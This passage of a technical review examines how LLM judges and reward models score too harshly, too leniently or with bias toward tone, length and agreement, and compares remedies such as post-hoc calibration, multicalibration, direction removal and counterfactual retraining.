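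| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation of the judges on ENEM, but it scored essays 147 points too low on average. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would pass on their human scores but fail on Nova Lite's.

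The human scores for ENEM are a weak reference because they come from websites that mark practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them. If those markers were generous, the judges would look harsher than they are. This wouldn't affect the 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient judges, because both are compared with the same human scores.

ASAP is a better standard because two trained raters scored every essay independently. All eleven judges were harsher than the raters on each of the four essay sets. The average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the set, while the two raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0%.

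Scores from eleven graders will usually cover a wider range than scores from two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the judges. Trained raters are also a demanding standard for agreement, because people who rate without shared training, such as reviewers of research papers, can differ far more.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Simple averages are enough to compare these judges because they all scored the same essays. Human raters usually mark different batches, so a low average could mean either a harsh rater or a weak batch. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two. Sunkavalli's version is

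log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

where Pₖ is the probability that a judge gives score category k for one competency, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the category just below. The quality of the essay is θ, the severity of the judge is α, and the difficulty of the competency is δ. The term ρ allows for differences between the three rounds of scoring, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from category k − 1 to category k. The human reference has an α of zero.

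Suppose the human reference is equally likely to give an essay 120 or 160 for one competency, so the right-hand side is zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an α of 2.34, so its odds of giving 160 instead of 120 are exp(−2.34), or about 0.10. When it gives one of these two scores, it gives 160 9% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B has an α of −0.38, so it gives 160 about 59% of the time in the same case.

The model assumes that the five competency scores are independent after accounting for the essay, the judge and the competency, but each judge's five scores rose and fell together much more than this assumption allows. Sunkavalli therefore treats the model as descriptive and checks its conclusions against plain averages, which rank the judges in the same order.

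The model also assigns each judge a single severity for all essays, but severity varied with essay quality. On ENEM, the judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth.

Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Human scores depend partly on luck, so the essays with the lowest scores include some unlucky ones. A second grader would tend to score those higher and the lucky essays at the top lower.

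With ASAP, Sunkavalli could reduce this problem by sorting the essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. On two of the four essay sets, all eleven judges were still harsher on better essays. The third set showed no such trend. On the fourth, a set of long narratives, the judges were typically harsher on weaker essays.

### Accepting wrong feedback

For a judge that only accepts or rejects work, the true positive rate (the share of valid items it accepts) and the true negative rate (the share of invalid items it rejects) are more informative than an average score. Jain and colleagues tested 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on programming feedback. Most were agreeable, with a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest true negative rate (53.5%) but the lowest true positive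 rate (83.8%).

Human experts had labelled 453 of the 5,973 comments on 366 faulty programs as invalid. Some of these gave incorrect advice, and others referred to code the student hadn't written. The next table applies the two rates to all 5,973 comments.

| | A judge at 96% and 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Valid comments accepted (of 5,520) | 5,299 | 4,626 |
| Invalid comments accepted (of 453) | 340 | 211 |
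| Share of all comments accepted | 94% | 81% |

The true share of valid comments is 92%. Judged by its total, Gemini 2.5 Pro is harsh, since it accepts far too few comments. Yet it still accepts almost half of the invalid ones. (Jain's team correct such totals with a regression that estimates both rates.)

The two judges in the table may be equally good at telling valid comments from invalid ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, assumes that a judge gives each comment an internal score and accepts those above a threshold. If the scores of valid and invalid comments follow bell curves of equal width, both pairs of rates imply that the centres are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. Under this assumption, the judges differ only in their thresholds, and Gemini's is higher. The calculation is rough because 96% and 25% are limits that most of the models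 exceeded or fell short of, not one model's measured rates.

The same judge could be too harsh on good essays and too lenient on bad feedback, because rejecting a comment usually requires finding a specific mistake and marking down an essay doesn't. A judge that rarely gives high scores can take 100 points off a good essay without identifying any fault. But if feedback tells a student to change "<" to "<=" in a loop that was already right, the judge must work out what the loop does and what the assignment requires, and it will probably accept the comment if it overlooks the mistake. The two studies have no models in common, so they don't show whether any one model does both.

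Judges also overlook faults when they have many rules to check. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) asked judges whether chatbot responses broke rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. In one response, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it checked only that rule, but found no violations when it checked all the rules together.

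In another example from Liao and colleagues, a chatbot told a user who felt "buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged this as encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked only the rule on illegal behaviour, but as encouraging safe behaviour when it checked the full set of 57 rules.

When the two verdicts differed, the judge was almost always more lenient with the larger set, and all the models became less consistent as the set grew. A change in verdict alone doesn't show which verdict people would agree with, although the stricter one seems right in both of these examples.

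### Scores pulled towards the middle

A judge can also be lenient on poor work and harsh on good work, a pattern called central tendency. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found it in a medical test that asks patients to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Human raters score each drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment.

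Four language models that accept images scored 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score from 0 to 5. They tended to give 1 to drawings that people had scored 0, and 4 to drawings that people had scored 5. Because these errors are only one point, they barely affect a common measure of agreement, the share of scores within one point of the human score, which was 92% for GPT-5.

Some compression is unavoidable, because a grader can only err upwards on a 0 and downwards on a 5. But image models the researchers trained on human-scored drawings produced scores spread much like the human ones. Giving 30 scored examples to GPT-5, five for each level, did not remove the compression, and neither did taking the clinical terms out of the prompt.

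The errors were large enough to affect screening. If a score of 3 or below counts as a sign of impairment, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have flagged 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, compared with 69% for Claude Sonnet 4, 55% for GPT-5.4 and 19% for GPT-5. People had scored about half of these good drawings 4 and the rest 5, so Gemini must have given a 3 or lower to many of the 5s. Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.4 were therefore harsher on good drawings than the typical error of scoring a 5 as a 4.

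Central tendency also makes average severity depend on the mix of work. Suppose a judge turns a human score of h into

2.5 + 0.6 × (h − 2.5)

so that a 0 becomes a 1 and a 5 becomes a 4. If half of the drawings deserve a 4 and half a 5, the judge's average is 0.8 points too low. If half deserve a 0 and half a 1, it is 0.8 points too high. Researchers who tested this judge on only one of these groups would call it harsh or lenient, depending on the group.

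### A judge close to the human average

*PsychAgent* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) compared Gemini 3 with two graduate students who had psychology-related training. All three rated 522 counselling dialogues, written by three AI counsellors, from 1 to 5 on ethics, interaction, intervention and perception. Gemini's ratings averaged 0.022 points below one student's and 0.043 below the other's. These gaps are about 0.5% and 1.1% of the range, similar to the gap between trained raters on ASAP.

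The average difference is small partly because higher and lower scores cancelled out. Gemini scored one counsellor 0.096 points higher than the first student did, but scored the counsellor that all three raters considered weakest 0.170 points lower. It was also slightly harsher than the second student on the weakest counsellor. A judge with central tendency would have been more lenient on that counsellor, so this bias is not universal either.

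Several things could explain the small gap. The raters shared a detailed rubric that made 3 the default and required clear evidence for a 4 or 5. About 80% of the ratings were still 4s and 5s, which left less room for disagreement. Gemini 3 may also be less severe than other models, but the study tested no other judge.

### What changes a judge's severity

An instruction to be tough should make a judge stricter. If that is its only effect, the judge will reject more incorrect answers and more correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more of both than the other judges of programming feedback did. A higher true negative rate after such an instruction is therefore not enough to show that the judge has become better at finding mistakes. A developer would also need to check how many correct answers it now rejects.

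Strict instructions also don't necessarily make a judge harsher than people who follow the same instructions. In Yang and colleagues' study, all three raters used a rubric that called for giving 5s sparingly, and Gemini's average stayed close to the students'.

The grading scale also affects severity. Sunkavalli had eleven judges grade some of the ENEM essays with a single score out of 1,000 instead of five scores out of 200. This made some judges harsher and others more lenient, with shifts of up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores (roughly 140 points) in one direction and 0.41 (roughly 75 points) in the other.

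*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even slight changes to an LLM judge can make it score the same response differently. Rewording the instructions can also change which judges are the harshest. Paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric left the order of the judges largely intact (Kendall's τ = 0.89), but paraphrasing the English one made about 22% of the pairs of judges switch places (τ = 0.56). By contrast, changing the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

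Updating a judge model can change its severity by more than most judges differ from the human reference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored ENEM essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between school years, its students would appear to have become much worse at writing. Of the five version changes Sunkavalli examined, three made the judge harsher and two made it more lenient.

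Developers also train models to have a particular character, a stable set of dispositions and values. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges trained to have different characters gave different scores to the same stories. The judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own model family, so the differences look more like different grading standards than favouritism.

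The position a text argues for can also affect its score. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked judges to rate how persuasive texts were. The judges scored a bare assertion of a view they had acquired in training higher than a well-crafted argument against that view, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. A judge could therefore seem harsh on one set of persuasive essays and lenient on another because the essays argue for different positions.

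### Whether judges have a general negativity bias in scoring

Whether a judge is harsh or lenient depends on the model, the task and the quality of the work, so the evidence doesn't support a general negativity bias. The best evidence for one is essay grading in two languages, where nearly all the judges were harsher than people. But a general bias should also make judges quick to reject work, and most of the judges of programming feedback accepted nearly everything.

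A judge's harshness on essays is also weak evidence of how it reacts to tone, because it could take 100 points off every essay without penalising the angry ones more than the cheerful ones.

Some models may be harsher than others across several tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the smallest share of valid programming feedback among 14 models, and it flagged more good clock drawings than the three other models tested. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest of 12 judges on ENEM, was the sixth harshest of 11 on ASAP. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge on ENEM, was harsher than Sonnet 4.6 on ASAP.

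## Correcting scores and retraining graders

A developer whose grader reacts too strongly to tone can change the instructions, adjust the scores afterwards, edit the grader's internal calculations or retrain it. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on other features, such as length. The main exception is a training method that covered twelve biases, including emotional tone, but its published results after training don't report the effect on tone separately.

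### Instructions, detectors and panels

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge in the prompt to ignore tone. The experiments with emotional rewrites used prompts that don't mention tone, so they don't measure how much this would help. Evidence on similar instructions is discouraging. Some judges still favoured the first or the longer answer after Zheng's team told them to disregard order and length, and the judges in the study by Zahraei's team still favoured their own views after being told to rate only rhetoric.

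A blanket instruction to ignore tone would also be wrong for a condolence note. "Ignore tone unless the request calls for a particular one" is more sensible, but the judge still has to decide which requests do.

Another option is to have a model check verdicts for bias. In 2024 tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo recognised sentiment bias in 96% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 72%. Those rates are promising, but a detector's usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose tone has changed 100 verdicts out of 1,000. A detector that catches 96 of them but also flags a fifth of the other 900 raises 276 warnings, of which only about a third are correct.

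Detecting a bias also doesn't correct the verdict. A developer could rewrite both answers in a neutral tone and have the judge grade them again, but rewriting can change more than the tone. In *RATE*, for example, a model rewriting a review also corrected its typos.

A second judge can check the first if it doesn't make the same mistakes, but tone often misleads both. When one 2026 judge changed its verdict after an emotional rewrite, another also changed its verdict 81% of the time. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that tone affected neither.

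Jain and colleagues tested a larger panel of 14 judges on their programming feedback. A simple majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. A "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid, raised this to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of the valid comments. The panel can't catch a mistake that every judge misses, and more than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14.

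A veto suits judges that accept too many answers. It could worsen a bias against angry answers, because four judges that dislike the tone could reject a correct answer that the other ten accept.

Averaging reward models has a similar weakness, because if the models all favour long answers, their average does too. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) combined pairs of leading reward models and compared each pair with a single model whose scores they had corrected for length. The corrected model usually did better unless the pair included a much stronger partner.

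### Subtracting what a feature predicts

The correction that Huang and colleagues used needs no human labels and doesn't change the reward model. It assumes that each reward has two parts:

reward = calibrated reward + bias(c)

where c is a measurable feature, such as length. To estimate the bias for an answer, the method averages the rewards of other answers with a similar c. The corrected gap between answers A and B is

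(rA − rB) − (average reward at A's value of c − average reward at B's value of c)

A refined version replaces the plain average with a line fitted mostly to the answers closest in length, and gives less weight to outliers.

On RewardBench, this refined version raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.9 points. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every character raised them by 2.2 points, and combining the two methods raised them by 3.1. The refined version alone lowered the scores of five models, by about a point at most. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text instead of length produced a gain of 1.9 points.

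The gain from correcting for length is partly due to the benchmark. Always choosing the shorter answer would get 60% of RewardBench right, and about 90% of one difficult subset, so almost any method that reduces a preference for length should improve scores there.

A separate experiment on training is therefore better evidence. The researchers used original and corrected rewards to choose training examples for a version of Llama 3 8B. With one reward model, the correction raised the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 42% to 51% and shortened its average reply from about 2,400 characters to 1,870.

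The method could use a tone score in place of length, although Huang's team didn't test this. Suppose a reward model adds 1.5 points to every warm answer. The table shows how the correction would affect two sets of hypothetical answers. The first set answers maths questions, where warmth is unrelated to quality. The second responds to people seeking counselling, where the warm answers are better by one point on average.

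| Task | Tone | True quality | Reward | Average for that tone | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Plain | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Maths | Warm | 1, 2, 3 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 3.5 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Counselling | Plain | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Counselling | Warm | 2, 3, 4 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 4.5 | −1, 0, 1 |

In maths, the correction works perfectly. Before it, a warm answer with a quality of 2 scored 3.5, while a plain answer with a quality of 3 scored only 3. After it, the plain answer scores 1 and the warm one scores 0.

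In counselling, the average rewards for warm and plain answers differ by 2.5 points, of which 1.5 are bias and 1 is real quality. The correction removes all 2.5 points, so a warm answer with a quality of 3 and a plain answer with a quality of 2 both score 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the warm answer should win 73% of the time, but the corrected scores give it a 50% chance.

The correction would do harm even if the reward model had no bias, because it makes the average scores of warm and plain answers equal whatever caused the difference. The warm counselling answers would still average one point more than the plain ones, and the method would subtract that point. A warm answer would then have only a 27% chance of beating an equally good plain one.

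The same problem can arise with a grader that penalises emotional language. If chatbots apologise mainly when they fail, apologetic answers are worse on average. Equalising the scores would give those failures an undeserved bonus.

Huang and colleagues recognise that quality may depend on the feature, as it does on length when users ask for concise answers. They therefore let developers multiply the amount subtracted by a constant, γ. In the counselling example, the right value is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, but someone has to judge the answers to find it, because the rewards alone don't show how much of the 2.5-point gap reflects quality.

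### Correcting scores with human labels

Jain and colleagues use human labels to correct the estimated share of a chatbot's answers that are valid. If we know how often a judge is right about valid answers (v⁺) and invalid ones (v⁻), we can rearrange their formula for the share it accepts:

true share valid = (share accepted − (1 − v⁻)) / (v⁺ + v⁻ − 1)

If a judge accepts 96% of valid comments, rejects 25% of invalid ones, and accepts 94.4% of all comments, the formula estimates that 92.4% are valid. The denominator is only 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the share accepted changes the estimate by nearly five points. Errors in v⁺ and v⁻ also have large effects.

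Jain's team therefore estimate all the unknowns together. Their 14 judges checked feedback from 14 language models, which gives 196 acceptance rates. A regression on these rates estimates 42 unknowns, which are the share of each model's feedback that is valid and each judge's v⁺ and v⁻. The regression also penalizes estimates that depart from values established by human labels.

Without human labels, the largest error in the estimated shares was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one model's feedback made the regression about as accurate as the best panel, and labels for five models reduced the error to 1.2 points. The minority veto's largest error was 2.8 points, but 1.2 and 2.8 aren't quite comparable. Fitting on five labelled sets left only one for each test, so 1.2 is an average of errors on single sets, while 2.8 is the worst of six results.

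Labelling the feedback from five models took about 200 hours of work. The method also corrects only the total for each model, not individual verdicts.

It also assumes that a judge is equally accurate about every model's feedback, which wouldn't be true of a judge that reacts to tone. Suppose 90% of a brusque chatbot's comments are valid, but the judge accepts only 86% of the valid ones because of their tone. It then accepts 84.9% of all the comments. With the usual v⁺ of 96%, the formula estimates that only 47% are valid. A panel of judges would reduce this error only if the other judges didn't have the same bias.

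*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) corrects individual verdicts with a method that aims to make a judge's stated probabilities match human choices within many groups of comparisons, a property called multicalibration. Suppose a judge gives the first of two counselling answers an average 80% chance of being preferred when it is the warmer one, but people choose it only 65% of the time. The judge is overconfident by 15 points in that group, so the method lowers its probabilities. If people also chose the warmer answer 80% of the time, the method would leave the judge's preference for warmth in place.

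CallM's main advantage over subtracting averages is that it removes only the part of a preference that people don't share. Bridge, the statistical model of the gap between human and LLM scores, follows the same principle but uses features that researchers name in advance.

CallM doesn't need such a list. The judge estimates the probability that people will prefer the first of two answers. A language model, which in the main tests was the judge itself, converts each answer into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the text. CallM subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the result. An algorithm then searches for groups of comparisons in which the judge's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, and adjusts those probabilities.

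The researchers tested CallM on five datasets containing between 709 and 73,900 comparisons. They measured the largest mismatch with human choices in groups defined by answer order, length, and whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. CallM reduced this mismatch by a median of about 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. When the algorithm also received the group labels directly, the remaining error for length fell by a further 32% on average.

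None of these groups concerned tone. An embedding probably contains some information about tone, so CallM might correct a bias against gloomy answers without anyone naming it. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proves a bound on the bias in an unnamed group, but the bound is useful only if the embedding captures the pattern of the judge's errors or the group itself. The bound is also weaker for rare groups, which is a serious limitation for angry answers because chatbots seldom write them.

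The result can be no better than the human choices. If voters reward flattery, CallM will teach the judge's scores to reward it too.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model while it calculates the score, using a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. The method relies on the observation that a feature of a text often corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal state, which is a list of thousands of numbers.

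To find the direction for hedging, the researchers gave the reward model the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They recorded the internal state just before the final layer, averaged it for each version and subtracted one average from the other. Rescaling the result to a length of 1 gives a direction p. For any new answer with internal state h, they use

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

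where p · h measures how far the state extends in that direction, and α is the strength of the correction. With α = 1, the final layer receives a state from which the direction is completely absent.

As a toy example for tone, suppose the state h has only two numbers and p is (0.6, 0.8). A plain answer has the state (2, 1), and a cheerful version has (2.6, 1.8). If the final layer adds the two numbers, the rewards are 3 and 4.4. For the plain answer, p · h is 2, so the correction subtracts 2p, or (1.2, 1.6). For the cheerful one, p · h is 3, so it subtracts 3p, or (1.8, 2.4). Both states become (0.8, −0.6) and both rewards become 0.2, which removes the 1.4-point bonus for cheerfulness.

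The method worked well on hedging. After the correction, all five reward models penalised hedged answers less. They still scored the direct version higher when they had identified the right answer, but scored the hedged version higher when they hadn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, whereas the correction for length lowered it to 69.3%.

The method could not reduce the models' agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing their agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. The researchers suggest that the reward model represents agreement along the same directions as information it needs.

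The study didn't test tone, which could behave like either feature. Its hedging was one fixed phrase, whereas tone runs through a whole answer and overlaps with friendliness, confidence and clarity. A developer could calculate a direction for tone from CALM's public rewrites, but if those rewrites are also less clear than the originals, the direction will partly represent clarity. Removing it would then make the reward model worse at recognising a clear explanation.

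The right strength also varies. In the test of stated confidence, full strength raised the correlation with accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model. For another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half strength left it unchanged.

Unlike subtracting averages, this correction allows the relationship between length and reward to vary by prompt. That is useful when a reward model chooses among many answers to the same prompt. In a test with 64 answers per prompt, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04, and did better than Huang's method. The correction requires access to the model's internal state, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

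### Retraining on altered answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the grader itself, retraining reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds edited examples to the training data. They took the pairs of chosen and rejected answers that had trained the models and selected those in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, and the new training pair ranked the original chosen answer above the rewritten one. The researchers trained the models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

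On average, conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs and RewardBench scores hardly changed, but the results varied by feature.

| Feature | Change in conflict with the human majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The two increases occurred because the new examples trained the reward models to penalize agreeable answers and lists. Before retraining, the models already chose agreeable answers slightly less often than people did, and chose lists about as often.

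The method adds a feature only to rejected answers, so it can only push a grader away from that feature. It suits graders that overrate the feature. To use it for tone, a developer would first need to know the direction of the bias. Reward models showed at most a mild preference for a positive tone, and LLM judges marked emotional answers down, so adding cheerful or angry text to rejected answers could easily make the bias worse.

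Fein and colleagues found signs of such overcorrection for length. Developers trained several newer reward models on data curated to remove the old preference for long answers. On school maths problems, these models were less likely to rank a right answer above a wrong one when the right answer was wordy.

Zhou and colleagues trained graders on all twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench, including tone. For style biases, GPT-4o wrote new rejected answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed the biasing feature. It then checked that the chosen answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed. Two PhD students checked 14 of the remaining examples for tone. They found the intended tone in 13 and judged the chosen answer better in all 14.

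The LLM judge, based on Qwen2.5-7B, first learned from GPT-4o's explanations, about 100 for each type of bias. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each right verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted one. The reward models learned to score the chosen answer above both the original rejected answer and the altered one.

The next table averages over all the biases that apply to each grader. Sensitivity is again the share of right verdicts that a cue turned wrong.

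| Grader | Training | Accuracy, original pairs (%) | Accuracy, cue added (%) | Sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Qwen) | None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| LLM judge (Qwen) | Without altered answers | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| LLM judge (Qwen) | With altered answers | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Reward model (Qwen) | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Reward model (Qwen) | With altered answers | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
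| Reward model (Llama) | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
| Reward model (Llama) | With altered answers | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

Sensitivity fell by more than half in all three graders. Part of the judge's drop came from the general training, which reduced its sensitivity to 20.7% even without the altered answers.

However, the retrained graders were 5 to 6.5 percentage points more accurate when the cues were present. If they had learned to ignore the cues, their accuracy should have been about the same with or without them. Most likely, they learned to penalise the cues. In both the training data and the test, the cue, a feature of style such as tone, appears in the worse answer, so a grader can raise its score by marking down every answer that has it.

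In CALM, judges were right only 30% of the time when the better answer had an emotional tone. Retraining could make this worse. A judge that learned to dislike emotion even more would score very well on JudgeBiasBench but do worse on those pairs. Running the retrained graders on CALM's rewrites would show whether this happens.

A safer training set would make good and bad answers cheerful equally often. For each original pair, one new example would rank a cheerful good answer above a plain bad one, and another would rank a plain good answer above a cheerful bad one. Cheerfulness would then not predict which answer is better, so these examples would not teach the grader to reward or penalise it.

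Retraining also somewhat reduced general ability. On JudgeBench, another test of judging, the LLM judge scored 49.7% with the altered answers and 53.4% without them. The two reward models scored 2.6 and 4.0 points lower than with ordinary training, although their results on other benchmarks were mostly similar or better. Increasing the share of altered answers in the judge's training pairs from a fifth to half didn't help. Sensitivity was slightly higher, at 11.9%, and the judge's score on a third benchmark, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

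### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ most in what they need from people and in what they do to a tone that users want.

| Remedy | Human labels | Other requirements | Tested on tone? | Likely effect where tone matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Some, to measure false alarms | An extra model call per verdict | Yes, for detection only | Depends on how the developer replaces the verdict |
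| Minority veto | Some, to choose the threshold | Many judges | No | May reject more answers for their tone |
| Post-hoc reward calibration | None | A tone score for each answer | No | Removes real quality along with bias |
| Agreeableness regression | About 1,000 comments per chatbot | Many judges | No | Corrects totals, not verdicts |
| CallM | Hundreds to tens of thousands of comparisons | An embedding of each answer | No | Keeps preferences that people share |
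| Mechanistic reward shaping | Few or none | Access to the internal state | No | Removes tone from every score |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | Existing preference data | Retraining | No | Penalises the tone |
| JudgeBiasBench training | Existing preference data | Retraining | Yes, but with no separate result | Probably penalises the tone |

Human judgement is scarcer than computing power, which is rarely the obstacle. Post-hoc calibration corrected 300,000 rewards in 30 seconds on one ordinary processor, and Zhou and colleagues retrained their graders on eight GPUs. Human judgement is needed most where tone affects quality.

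A grader that can't register tone would judge counselling replies poorly. Suppose someone writes that they haven't slept since their father died, and two replies give the same advice, one gently and the other briskly. If a developer had removed all of the grader's reaction to tone, it would score the replies equally, and training a chatbot on those scores wouldn't favour the gentle one. A grader that had learned to penalise emotion would be worse, because it would push the chatbot towards the brisk reply.

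Developers can easily miss this danger if they measure success only by how few verdicts change after an emotional rewrite, because a grader that ignores tone entirely gets a perfect score on that test.

One solution is to apply a correction only to some requests. Post-hoc calibration and mechanistic reward shaping both leave the original reward model intact, so a developer can switch them on for arithmetic and off for counselling. Retraining is harder to confine because the same weights grade every request, so the developer would have to include counselling examples in which the warmer answer is better.

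For requests where tone matters, the correction should be based on human choices about tone, and a modest number of them may be enough to detect a large bias. If people choose the warmer of two counselling answers 65% of the time, 100 independent comparisons would estimate that share to within about 9 percentage points, which is enough to detect the bias of a judge that chooses the warmer answer 80% of the time. Estimating the share to within 3 points would take nearly 1,000 comparisons. A developer would also need separate samples for other kinds of request.
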